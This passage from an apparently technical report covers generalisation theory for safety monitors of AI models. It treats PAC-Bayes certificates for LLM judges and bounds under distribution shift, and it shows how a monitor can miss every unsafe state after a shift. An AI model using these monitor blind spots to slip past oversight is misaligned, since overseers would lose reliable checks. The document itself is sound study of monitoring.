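| Thresholds on the whole numbers | $1/n$ | $e^{-n}$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ | almost $e^{-n}$ |
| Rules that flag a single whole number | $\ln(n)/n$ | $e^{-n}$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ | almost $e^{-n}$ |
| Thresholds between 0 and 1 | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ | $o(n^{-1/2})$ |

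The second row shows that ERM's error can shrink much more slowly than another method's. Suppose states are whole numbers and all of them are safe. Every threshold in the class flags all numbers from some point upward, so ERM must put its threshold above the largest number in the sample, possibly immediately above. It then wrongly flags every larger number, and for some distributions these numbers have a total probability of about $1/n$. A method that can also choose never to flag makes no errors. If there is a real boundary, the first unsafe number that can occur has a fixed probability, so the chance that it is missing from the sample falls exponentially with $n$.

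This advantage disappears on a continuous range, because there are always more states between the true boundary and the nearest sampled state, and no method can determine their labels. For the threshold monitor, ERM therefore converges as fast as any method can, up to constant factors.

The constants in these faster rates depend on $P$, which the learner does not know. With risks of 49% and 51%, the exponential decline begins only after several thousand states, and with risks of 49.9% and 50.1% it would take a hundred times as many. A worst-case bound is pessimistic, but someone planning to collect data can compute it in advance from $n$, $\delta$ and the capacity of the class.

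## Why large networks generalise although they can fit any labels

The capacity bounds in the previous section are uninformative for large neural networks, because these networks can fit any labels. Yet they often do well on new cases.

### The random-label experiment

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 images whose labels had been replaced with random ones, and the networks still fit the training set. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) describes the resulting puzzle. A network large enough to memorise random labels can also fit the real labels perfectly, and when it does, it predicts well on unseen images.

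CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so with random labels every rule errs on 90% of new cases, and a network that fits the sample perfectly has a sampling gap of 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the class of rules and the sample size takes the same value for random and real labels. It must be at least 90 points to hold for random labels, so it is useless for real ones. A better explanation must account for the data, the training algorithm or the particular rule that training returned.

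### Eighty points in several thousand dimensions

Much simpler classifiers can also fit any labels. Many monitors for language models are linear rules on the model's activations: they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and flag the state if the sum is positive. Suppose there are 4,096 activations and 80 labelled states, with labels $y_i$ of +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. A weight vector $w$ fits the sample perfectly if

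$$w \cdot x_i = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, 80.$$

These are 80 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. They have a solution for every choice of labels if no state is a weighted sum of the others. States drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability 1. The linear rule can therefore produce all $2^{80}$ (about $10^{24}$) labellings.

Zero training error on these 80 states does not show that the rule will generalise, because a rule fitted to coin-flip labels would also reach zero training error and then be wrong on half of all new states. Holding back 40 of the states gives an unbiased estimate of the error on new states, but the error bar from Hoeffding's inequality is 21 percentage points.

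Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that, for $n$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions, the share of labellings that a linear rule through the origin can fit equals the probability of at most $d-1$ heads in $n-1$ fair coin flips. With 4,096 activations, such a rule can fit every labelling of up to 4,096 states, half the labellings of 8,192 states and practically none of the labellings of 10,000. A perfect fit to 10,000 states would therefore be strong evidence that the activations carry information about the labels.

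### What uniform convergence cannot explain

The bounds in the previous section hold for every rule in the class at once, which is called uniform convergence. A natural fix is to apply them to a smaller class of only the rules that training is likely to return. After 2017, many researchers tried this, using measures such as how far the weights move from their starting values.

Nagarajan and Kolter tested two such bounds on five-layer networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. As the sample grew, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, but the bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, because training on larger samples moved the weights further. The bounds improved when training used larger batches, so their failure depends partly on the training settings.

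They then proved that in some problems no smaller class can help. Their example is a linear classifier. As a numerical example, let the states have $D = 1{,}024n$ noisy dimensions.

1. Each state has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and consists of two parts. The signal part is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{n}$. The noise part $z$ consists of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance $32/D$, so its squared length is about 32.
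2. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step on each state. The resulting weights are $2nu$ for the signal part and $\sum_i y_i z_i$ for the noise part. The second vector is a record of the noise in the sample.
3. On a fresh state, the signal adds $4y$ to the classifier's score. The fresh noise is unrelated to the recorded noise and adds a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D} = 1$. The classifier errs on only about 0.003% of fresh states.
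4. On a training state, the signal again adds $4y$. The state's own noise is part of the record and adds about $32y$, so the score is about $36y$ and the classifier is right.
5. Now reverse the sign of every noise vector in the sample, keeping the signals and labels. The score becomes about $4y - 32y = -28y$, and the classifier is wrong on every state.
6. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original one.

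A uniform bound may fail on a fraction $\delta$ of samples, but the excluded samples must be the same for every rule. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all samples, neither the sample nor its reversal is excluded. At least one of these samples produces a learned rule with population risk below some tiny $\varepsilon$ but empirical risk 1 on the reversed sample. Any uniform bound on $|R_P(h) - \hat{R}_S(h)|$ must therefore be at least $1-\varepsilon$, although the learned rule's actual sampling gap on its own training sample is at most $\varepsilon$.

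This holds even if the class contains only rules that gradient descent returns, all of which have a population risk below $\varepsilon$. The proof depends on the bound being two-sided, because the empirical risk on the reversed sample is far above the population risk, whereas a monitor's user only worries about it being far below. A bound on only the direction that worries the user could survive, but Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. Their result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. It does not apply to arguments from algorithmic stability, which is how little the learned rule changes when one training example changes.

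The example is artificial because the strength of the signal and the number of noisy dimensions depend on $n$. But the same team found similar behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the sample grew. The team then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample had the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it, even with about 60,000 points.

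### Harmless overfitting

In the linear example, the classifier memorises the noise in its sample and still predicts well. This is called benign overfitting, and it can occur even when some of the labels are wrong. Suppose that 10% of the training labels are flipped at random. The signal weights shrink from $2nu$ to $1.6nu$, because the wrong labels cancel some of the right ones. On a mislabelled training state, the signal now pulls the score by 3.2 towards the true label, but the recorded noise pulls it by 32 towards the wrong one, so the classifier fits the wrong label. On a fresh state, the signal still pulls the score by 3.2 towards the true label, but the noise is random with standard deviation 1, so the classifier predicts the wrong label only about 0.07% of the time.

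In 2020, Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when linear regression can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. The true pattern has to lie mostly in a few directions in which the data vary strongly. There must also be many more directions of weak variation than examples, so that the error from fitting the noise is spread thinly across them.

Double descent is a related effect, which Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named in 2019. As a model gains parameters, its test error typically falls, then rises to a peak when the model has just enough parameters to fit the sample exactly, and then falls again. Near the peak, practically only one rule fits the sample, and it may need huge weights. Beyond the peak, many rules fit, and common training methods tend to find one with small weights.

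Least-squares regression shows the effect in numbers. With $n$ examples, $p$ independent standard Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, fitting the noise adds an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1} \ \text{ if } p < n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1} \ \text{ if } p > n+1,$$

where the second formula is for the solution with the smallest weights. For 80 examples, this is about $1\sigma^2$ with 40 inputs, $78\sigma^2$ with 78, $80\sigma^2$ with 82 and only $0.02\sigma^2$ with 4,096.

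However, predictions can be poor even when noise contributes little to them. With 80 labelled states and 4,096 equally strong inputs, the smallest-weight solution captures on average only 80/4,096, or about 2%, of the true pattern, so it would predict almost nothing. Whether a linear monitor trained on 80 states predicts well therefore depends on whether the difference between safe and unsafe states lies along strong directions of the activations. Someone who does not know $P$ cannot tell from the theory whether it does, so benign overfitting and double descent help to explain why a monitor works but don't guarantee that it will.

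### Charging each rule for its description

PAC-Bayes bounds do provide guarantees for individual large models. They start from the union bound of the previous section, which divided the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among all rules. An unequal division works just as well. Before seeing the sample, assign each rule $h$ a weight $\pi(h)$, with weights that sum to at most 1, and allow its error bar to fail with probability $\pi(h)\delta$. The failure probabilities still sum to at most $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all rules together,

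$$R_P(h) \le \hat{R}_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the simplest generalisation bounds. The weights $\pi$ are called the prior, and the larger a rule's prior weight, the tighter its error bar. If a rule $h$ makes no errors on the sample, the argument for fast rates improves the bound to $(\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta})/n$.

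The threshold monitor shows the effect of the prior. If its threshold is limited to three decimals, there are 999 candidates, from 0.001 to 0.999. An engineer who expects a round number splits half of the prior weight equally among the nine thresholds 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and the other half equally among the remaining 990. The correct threshold, 0.8, makes no errors on a sample of 99 states, so its population risk is at most $(\ln 18 + \ln 20)/99$, or 5.9%, with 95% confidence. If 0.813 also makes no errors on the sample, its bound is 10.7%. Equal weights would give 10.0% for both, so a good guess tightens the bound, while a bad one loosens it but leaves it valid.

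The guarantee becomes false if the prior depends on the sample. For example, the linear rule that fits 80 coin-flip labels perfectly has a population risk of 50%, but someone who chose the prior after training could put all the weight on this rule and "prove" a risk of at most $\ln 20/80$, or 3.7%.

A practical way to choose a prior for a neural network is to fix a method for writing each rule $h$ as a string of bits. If no string is the beginning of another, the weights $\pi(h) = 2^{-L(h)}$, where $L(h)$ is the length of the string for $h$, sum to at most 1. The term $\ln(1/\pi(h))$ then equals $L(h)\ln 2$, so a rule that compresses well gets a tight bound, however many parameters it has.

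*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives an example of how short a description can be. It uses an adaptor, a small set of trained changes to an otherwise fixed large model, to modify a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The adaptor has one 2-bit number per layer and a 16-bit scale shared by all layers, for a total of 80 bits. Recording the length of this 80-bit string takes another 11 bits. The table compares the adaptor with a linear monitor that stores 4,096 weights at 16 bits each. Each entry is the amount that the square-root bound adds to the empirical risk at 95% confidence.

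| Rule | Bits | $n = 80$ | $n = 792$ | $n = 10{,}000$ | $n = 300{,}567$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact adaptor | 91 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Linear monitor | 65,561 | 16.9 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0.27 |

The linear monitor belongs to a far smaller model class than an 8-billion-parameter network, but its guarantee is worse because the sample had to determine many more bits. Less precise weights, or a rule that uses only a few activations, would improve the guarantee.

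Description length also explains the random-label experiment. At most $2^L$ rules have descriptions of $L$ bits or fewer, so the chance that any of them fits $n$ coin-flip labels is at most $2^{L-n}$. Fitting such labels therefore takes about $n$ bits, which adds at least 0.59 to the bound, so the bound correctly guarantees no better accuracy than guessing. Real labels follow patterns that a much shorter description may capture. The same network can then have a tight bound for real labels and a useless one for random labels, which is impossible with a bound based on capacity alone.

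The general PAC-Bayes bound covers monitors that pick a rule at random from a distribution $\rho$ each time they classify a state. In a slightly loosened version of the form that Lamb and colleagues use,

$$R_P(\rho) \le \hat{R}_S(\rho) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Here $R_P(\rho)$ and $\hat{R}_S(\rho)$ are average risks over rules drawn from $\rho$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ is the average of $\ln(\rho(h)/\pi(h))$ over rules $h$ drawn from $\rho$. It measures how far training moved from the prior. If $\rho$ puts all its probability on one rule $h$, the divergence equals $\ln(1/\pi(h))$, as before.

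### Certificates for language models

Until recently, bounds of this kind were too loose to be informative about large language models. Researchers have now computed useful bounds, often called certificates, for several types of model.

The judges that Lamb and colleagues certify are monitors as this report uses the term, because they are language models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. Each certificate gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the share of responses that a judge misclassifies. On BeaverTails, a benchmark with 300,567 training examples, the limits for five judges range from 16.9% to 22.6%, and the judges' measured error rates are only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points lower. With 792 examples from another benchmark, the limit for one judge is 39.4%, while its measured error rate is 20.4%.

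These results assume that the examples are independent draws from a fixed source, so the model under observation, its settings and the mix of prompts must all stay the same. The judge's original training data must also exclude the certification sample, or the prior would depend on it. Lamb and colleagues knew of no such overlap.

Setting aside about 10% of the examples as a held-out test set gave tighter error bounds than PAC-Bayes on the two smallest benchmarks, and roughly 1% was enough on a benchmark with about 29,000 examples. The main advantage of the PAC-Bayes certificate is that all the labelled examples can be used for training. Because the certificate uses the zero-one loss, it does not bound the miss rate separately.

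Compact adaptors also make it possible to certify models that solve problems by writing text. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) prove a lower bound on the expected accuracy on new prompts of a 4-billion-parameter model trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model generates text at random, so its accuracy on a single prompt is uncertain. They therefore express the text as a fixed function of the prompt, the adaptor and random noise whose distribution does not depend on the adaptor. With 64 attempts per prompt, the uncertainty from this noise is negligible.

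In four domains, with about 440,000 to 2.5 million training prompts each, the guaranteed accuracy is 6–11% below the trained model's measured accuracy and 9–51% above its accuracy before training. The second comparison matters more because it proves that training taught the model something that carries over to new prompts. The guarantee requires the prompts to be independent draws from one distribution.

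The need for independent samples is a bigger obstacle when a language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a long text. Whole documents may be independent, but a model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, and compressing it enough for a useful bound would ruin its performance. Finzi and colleagues therefore count tokens instead of documents as samples and allow each token to depend on all earlier ones. They bound the expected loss when each token is drawn afresh while the text before it stays as it was in training. This is narrower than the loss on entirely new texts, and the relation between the two is still not fully understood.

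The analysis covers models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best use of a given amount of computing power. In a worked example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), and the bound is about 1.8 nats higher, at 3.8. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45. The bound is loose, but it is still far below the loss of about 11 nats that results from guessing uniformly from the vocabulary of 50,000.

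Most of the 1.8 nats comes from the length of the model's description, which Finzi and colleagues obtain by rounding each parameter to a few bits. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (*Requential Coding*, 2026) found shorter descriptions by recording how a model was trained instead of its final parameters. A "student" model generates candidate training texts from a known random seed. A "teacher" model, which learns from real data, determines which candidate the student trains on next. The description lists only the numbers of the chosen candidates, and anyone with the seed can repeat the student's training from that list. The description stays short as long as the two models make similar predictions, whatever their size.

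With this method, the certified gap for a model with 247 million parameters is 0.26 nats per token. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1.8 nats above, because the tokens here are single characters from a set of 96, for which uniform guessing has a loss of only 4.6 nats. A fairer comparison is with the same bound computed for 4-bit parameters, which Qiu and colleagues beat on models with up to a billion parameters, even when rounding is assumed to cause no loss of accuracy. Their bounds also tighten as models and data grow together, because the description grows more slowly than the data. They make the same sampling assumption as Finzi and colleagues. Finding the chosen candidates would take an impractical amount of computing, but the bound only requires that a short description exists.

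All four certificates apply to a compressed or simplified model, which is often somewhat worse than the one a developer would otherwise use. On BeaverTails, the compact judges' error rates are 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of judges with standard adaptors, whose descriptions are so long that the certified limit on their error is 100%. The compact models of Zhu and colleagues keep 84–97% of the accuracy of the larger adaptors they learned from. Qiu and colleagues certify only the student model, not its teacher. Nagarajan and Kolter had pointed out the same limitation in their linear example, where deleting the noise weights leaves a simple classifier with a good bound that does not carry over to the original classifier.

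The certificates also assume that new cases follow the same distribution as the sample, so they bound the sampling gap but not the shift gap. If the prompts or the observed model change, Lamb and colleagues require a new certificate based on labelled examples from the new source. Zhu and colleagues also need labelled data from the new domain. In the threshold example, a monitor with $\hat{t} = 0.86$ errs on 6% of states under $P$, and a certificate could confirm an error rate close to that. If all states in deployment fall between 0.8 and 0.86, the same monitor misses every one of them.

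## How mismatch between training and deployment is measured

The guarantees in the last two sections apply to fresh states drawn from $P$. A monitor's error under $Q$ may differ, depending on which states become more common, whether their labels change, and whether the monitor errs on them. Researchers classify the change from $P$ to $Q$ by which part of the distribution stays the same, and they measure its size with a number that can be used to bound the deployment risk.

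### Three kinds of shift

There are two ways to split a joint distribution of states and labels into factors:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often each state occurs, and $P(y\mid x)$ is how likely a given state is to be unsafe. In the other factorisation, $P(y)$ gives the shares of safe and unsafe states, and $P(x\mid y)$ is the distribution of states within each group. Suppose the threshold monitor receives the pressure in a boiler, as a fraction of the highest value on the gauge.

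- **Covariate shift** changes $P(x)$ but not $P(y\mid x)$. For example, the boiler runs at high load more often than it did during data collection, but each pressure is exactly as dangerous as before.
- **Label shift** changes $P(y)$ but not $P(x\mid y)$. For example, engineers provoked unsafe states to fill half of the training set, while in normal operation such states are rare. The unsafe states that do occur look like the provoked ones.
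- **Concept shift** changes $P(y\mid x)$. For example, corrosion weakens the boiler, so some pressures that used to be safe no longer are.

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) treats these as simple special cases and calls label shift "prior shift". Many real changes are more complex.

Concept shift can be undetectable without labels. Suppose corrosion moves the boundary between safe and unsafe pressures from 0.8 to 0.7, while pressures stay uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A previously perfect monitor with a threshold of 0.8 now misclassifies 10% of all states, which is a third of the unsafe ones. The distribution of readings is the same as in training, so only labels from deployment can reveal the change.

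The kind of shift also depends on which variables the model takes as input. Kouw and Loog describe a medical system trained on older patients, which might treat as normal a blood pressure that would signal a health risk in a younger person. If blood pressure is the only input, moving to younger patients is a concept shift. If age is also an input, the same move is a covariate shift, because a given blood pressure at a given age still indicates the same health risk. The system may still fail in that case because its training set contains too few young patients.

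In the threshold example, the state determines the label, so a change in the share of unsafe states can be both a label shift and a covariate shift. This is impossible when safe and unsafe states can give the same reading, because label shift then changes $P(y\mid x)$, which covariate shift keeps fixed. For example, suppose a reading is ten times as common among unsafe states as among safe ones. If half of all states are unsafe, a state with that reading is unsafe with probability 10/11, or 91%. If one state in 10,000 is unsafe, the probability is only 0.1%.

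To name a shift is therefore to assume that a particular part of the distribution stays fixed. Zhao considers failing to check this assumption the most common mistake in this area.

### What label shift does to alarms

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of unsafe states and flags 1% of safe ones. Label shift changes neither rate, because each is measured only on states with the same label. But it can greatly change the share of alarms that are correct.

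Suppose one deployment state in 10,000 is unsafe. A million states then include 100 unsafe ones, of which the monitor flags 90. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 safe states, or 9,999. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, which is about 0.9%. On a training set where half the states are unsafe, 98.9% of its alarms are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of unsafe states, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

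$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Catching every unsafe state would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be real at the same miss rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

The error rate moves in the opposite direction. The risk under zero-one loss is $\pi m + (1-\pi)f$, so the shift gap is $(\pi_Q - \pi_P)(m - f)$, where $\pi_P$ and $\pi_Q$ are the shares of unsafe states in training and deployment. Here the error rate falls from 5.5% in training to 1.0% in deployment, a gap of −4.5 percentage points. By this measure deployment is easier than training, although the operator gets 111 false alarms for each real one. A monitor that never flags anything would have an even lower error rate, 0.01%. When unsafe states are rare, the operator therefore needs separate bounds on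 the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, not just a bound on the overall deployment risk.

### Density ratio and total variation

In one example of covariate shift, the boundary between safe and unsafe stays at 0.8, but half of the deployment states lie uniformly between 0.8 and 0.82 and the other half lie uniformly below 0.8. The threshold monitor, fixed at 0.81, errs on states between 0.80 and 0.81, which make up 1% of training states and 25% of deployment states. The shift gap is therefore 24 percentage points, and the monitor's miss rate rises from 5% to 50%.

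The density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ compares the probability densities of the two distributions at a state $x$. Between 0.8 and 0.82 it is 25, because deployment puts 50% of its states where training puts 2%. Below 0.8 it is 0.625, and above 0.82 it is zero. Under covariate shift,

$$R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big] \le C\,R_P(h), \qquad C = \max_x w(x).$$

The equality holds because weighting each training state by its density ratio turns an average over $P$ into an average over $Q$. The inequality replaces every weight by the largest one. With $C = 25$ and a training error of 1%, the bound is 25%. It is exact here because all the monitor's errors lie where the ratio is largest. (Some texts use the inverse. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, work with the smallest value of $p/q$, which is 0.04 in this example.)

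The same argument applies to the unsafe states alone. They are ten times as dense between 0.8 and 0.82 in deployment as in training, so the miss rate can rise at most tenfold, from 5% to 50%.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one set of states:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_B |Q(B) - P(B)|.$$

The states on which a rule errs are one such set. If the labels follow the same rule in both places, then

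$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

In the example, the difference is largest on the strip from 0.8 to 0.82, where it is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. The bound is therefore 49%, about twice the true error. Redko and colleagues define the distance with an extra factor of 2, which would make the bound 97%. Their version also allows for concept shift by adding the probability that a state's old and new labels differ.

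A third bound uses the mean of the squared density ratio instead of its maximum:

$$R_Q(h) \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[w(x)^2]\; R_P(h)}.$$

This is a special case of a result that Mansour and colleagues proved in 2009 and Redko and colleagues include in their survey. In the example, the mean squared ratio is 12.8. The table compares the three bounds for four fixed thresholds.

| Threshold | Training error | Deployment error | Maximum-ratio bound | Mean-square bound | Total-variation bound |
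|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 1% | 0.6% | 25% | 36% | 49% |
| 0.801 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 11% | 48% |
| 0.81 | 1% | 25% | 25% | 36% | 49% |
| 0.83 | 3% | 50% | 75% | 62% | 51% |

The maximum-ratio bound is proportional to the training error, so it is small when the monitor is very accurate. The total-variation bound never falls below 48%, but it is the tightest of the three at a threshold of 0.83, where the training error is larger. It is also less sensitive to new kinds of state. If 99% of deployment states follow the training distribution and 1% are unlike anything in training, the maximum density ratio is infinite and its bound is useless, whereas total variation adds only one percentage point to its bound.

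However, total variation can be large for a shift that hardly affects error. Suppose the training log rounds uniform pressures to two decimals, the deployed gauge does not, and labels depend on the recorded number. The set of two-decimal numbers has probability 1 in training and 0 in deployment, so the total variation is 1, the highest possible value. Yet a threshold of 0.81 misclassifies 1% of states in both training and deployment. Total variation is large here because it considers all sets of states, including sets that could not be exactly the states a threshold monitor misclassifies. For the same reason, total variation cannot be estimated from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, as Redko and colleagues note. Two samples from the same continuous distribution have no points in common, so some set always separates them perfectly.

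### The Ben-David bound, line by line

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues used a distance that considers only sets relevant to the class of rules. For two rules $h$ and $h'$, let $P(h \ne h')$ be the probability that they disagree on a state from $P$. The HΔH-divergence is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = 2\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \big|P(h\ne h') - Q(h\ne h')\big|.$$

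Two thresholds give different outputs exactly on the states between them, so the divergence for the threshold monitor depends only on the probabilities of intervals. In the rounding example, no interval's probability differs by more than one percentage point between training and deployment, so half the divergence is 0.01, while the total variation is 1. In the deployment example, the strip from 0.8 to 0.82 is an interval, so half the divergence is 0.48, the same as the total variation.

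The bound needs one more ingredient. Let $g$ be the rule in the class with the lowest sum of training and deployment errors, and let $\lambda = R_P(g) + R_Q(g)$ be that sum. For any rule $h$ in the class, and with the zero-one loss,

$$\begin{aligned}
R_Q(h) &\le Q(h\ne g) + R_Q(g)\\
&\le P(h\ne g) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + R_Q(g)\\
&\le R_P(h) + R_P(g) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + R_Q(g)\\
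&= R_P(h) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda.
\end{aligned}$$

1. If $h$ is wrong about a deployment state, then either it disagrees with $g$ or $g$ is wrong too.
2. By the definition of the divergence, moving from $Q$ to $P$ changes the probability of a disagreement by at most half the divergence.
3. If $h$ and $g$ disagree about a training state, one of them is wrong, because there are only two labels.
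4. The two errors of $g$ add up to $\lambda$.

The third term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of training and deployment errors that a single rule can achieve. In the deployment example it is zero, because a threshold of 0.8 makes no errors on either distribution, and the bound for a threshold of 0.81 is again 49%. In the corrosion example the distribution of pressures doesn't change, so the divergence is zero. But the boundary moves from 0.8 in training to 0.7 in deployment, so no threshold is right in both, and $\lambda = 10\%$. For a monitor with a threshold of 0.8, the bound equals the true deployment error.

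Computing $\lambda$ requires labels from deployment, and without them one can only assume that it is small. $\lambda$ can also make the bound loose when there is no shift. If $P$ and $Q$ are identical and label noise makes even the best rule err on 10% of states, then $\lambda$ is 20% and the bound for that rule is 30%. Redko and colleagues describe an alternative by Mansour and colleagues that measures how often $h$ disagrees with the best training rule instead of how often it errs, which here gives the correct 10%.

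The divergence, unlike $\lambda$, can be estimated from unlabelled states. The estimate depends on how well training states can be separated from deployment states by a classifier that marks where two rules disagree. Using a richer class can reveal differences that are undetectable with a simpler one, which raises the divergence, but a reliable estimate then requires larger samples. Even for thresholds, with 10,000 unlabelled states from each distribution and 95% confidence, the finite-sample bound adds 19 percentage points to allow for sampling error in the estimate.

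The Wasserstein distance handles the rounding example in another way. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn $P$ into $Q$. Undoing the rounding moves each state by 0.0025 on average, so the distance is 0.0025. Suppose that the expected loss at a state changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Under covariate shift,

$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + L\,W(P,Q).$$

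With $L = 10$, rounding can change the risk by at most 2.5 percentage points. In the deployment example the distance is about 0.14, so the bound for the same $L$ exceeds 100%. The bound applies only to losses smoother than the zero-one loss, which has no finite $L$ because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Redko and colleagues give a version that also covers concept shift but again adds a term $\lambda$.

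### Why a small distance and a low training error do not suffice

Suppose all training states below 0.7 are safe, all those above 0.9 are unsafe, and none fall in between, while all deployment states lie in that gap. The deployment states are all unsafe if the true boundary is 0.7 and all safe if it is 0.9. The labelled training data and the unlabelled deployment data look the same in both cases, so any given method returns the same monitor in both. Each of that monitor's deployment predictions is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its two deployment errors add up to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or more. Yet in either case, a threshold at the true boundary classifies every training and deployment state correctly, so $\lambda = 0$. Zhao proves more generally that if deployment can produce states that training never does, and nothing constrains their labels, no method can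 guarantee a low deployment error.

A small divergence is not enough by itself either. The following numbers illustrate an example that Redko and colleagues take from a 2010 paper by Ben-David and others. The training states are 0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99 and the deployment states are 0.00, 0.02, ..., 0.98. The states in each set are equally likely, but all the training states are safe and all the deployment states are unsafe. Any interval contains almost the same share of both sets, so half the divergence is only 0.02. Yet a monitor that flags nothing makes no errors in training and misses every state in deployment. The bound still holds because $\lambda = 1$, since every threshold that catches deployment states wrongly flags at least as many training states.

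Both examples are covariate shifts, because the same labelling applies to the training and deployment states. The 2010 paper proves that covariate shift with only a small $\lambda$, or with only a small divergence, does not guarantee low deployment error. In each case there are problems where any method, however large its labelled and unlabelled samples, has at least a 50% chance of erring on half or more of the deployment states. If the divergence and $\lambda$ are both small, the Ben-David bound guarantees that a low training error carries over to deployment, with or without covariate shift.

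A bounded density ratio ensures that training covers every state that can occur in deployment, but adapting to deployment can still take an impractical amount of data. Suppose there are a trillion possible states, all equally likely in training, and half of them are unsafe. Deployment states come either only from the safe half or only from the unsafe half. The class has two rules, "flag everything" and "flag nothing", so one of them is perfect in deployment. The density ratio is never above 2, and the divergence for this class is zero. A single labelled deployment state would show which rule is right. Without one, the only evidence is a deployment state that also appears in the labelled training sample. By a theorem of Ben-David and Urner (2012), which Redko and colleagues include, no method can guarantee an error below 10% with 90% confidence on all such problems with fewer than about 775,000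 labelled training states and unlabelled deployment states combined. This number grows with the square root of the number of possible states, so it becomes impractical when states are high-dimensional.

### When aligned features make the error worse

The Ben-David bound suggests adapting a neural network by training it so that its internal features still predict the training labels but do not let a second classifier distinguish training states from deployment states. This makes the divergence between the training and deployment features small. Features with the same distribution in both settings are called invariant representations.

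*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Han Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that aligning the features of training and deployment data can fail completely. In its example, training states are uniform between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are unsafe. Deployment states are uniform between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are unsafe. The rule "flag everything between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect for both. Adding 1 to every training state and subtracting 1 from every deployment state makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1, so the features are perfectly aligned. But the unsafe training states are now in the upper half and the unsafe deployment states in the lower half. Every rule based on these features has training and deployment errors that add up to 100%, so a rule that fits training perfectly is wrong about every deployment state. The alignment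 reduces the divergence to zero but raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

The team also proved a lower bound for cases where the share of unsafe states changes. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$, a measure of the difference between two distributions that ranges from 0 to 1. Let $P_Y$ and $Q_Y$ be the distributions of the labels, and $P_Z$ and $Q_Z$ those of the features. If the labels differ at least as much as the features do, then any rule $h$ based on the features satisfies

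$$R_P(h) + R_Q(h) \ge \tfrac12\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_Y,Q_Y) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_Z,Q_Z)\big)^2.$$

In the earlier example, half the training states are unsafe but only one in 10,000 deployment states is. If the features are perfectly aligned, meaning they have the same distribution in training and deployment, the formula implies that the training and deployment errors add up to at least 15.5%. For a monitor with only two outputs, counting raises this bound to 49.99%. Such a monitor flags the same share of states in both places, so to be accurate in training it must flag about half of them, and nearly half of all deployment states then trigger false alarms. Under label shift, forcing the features to match can therefore do more harm than leaving them alone.

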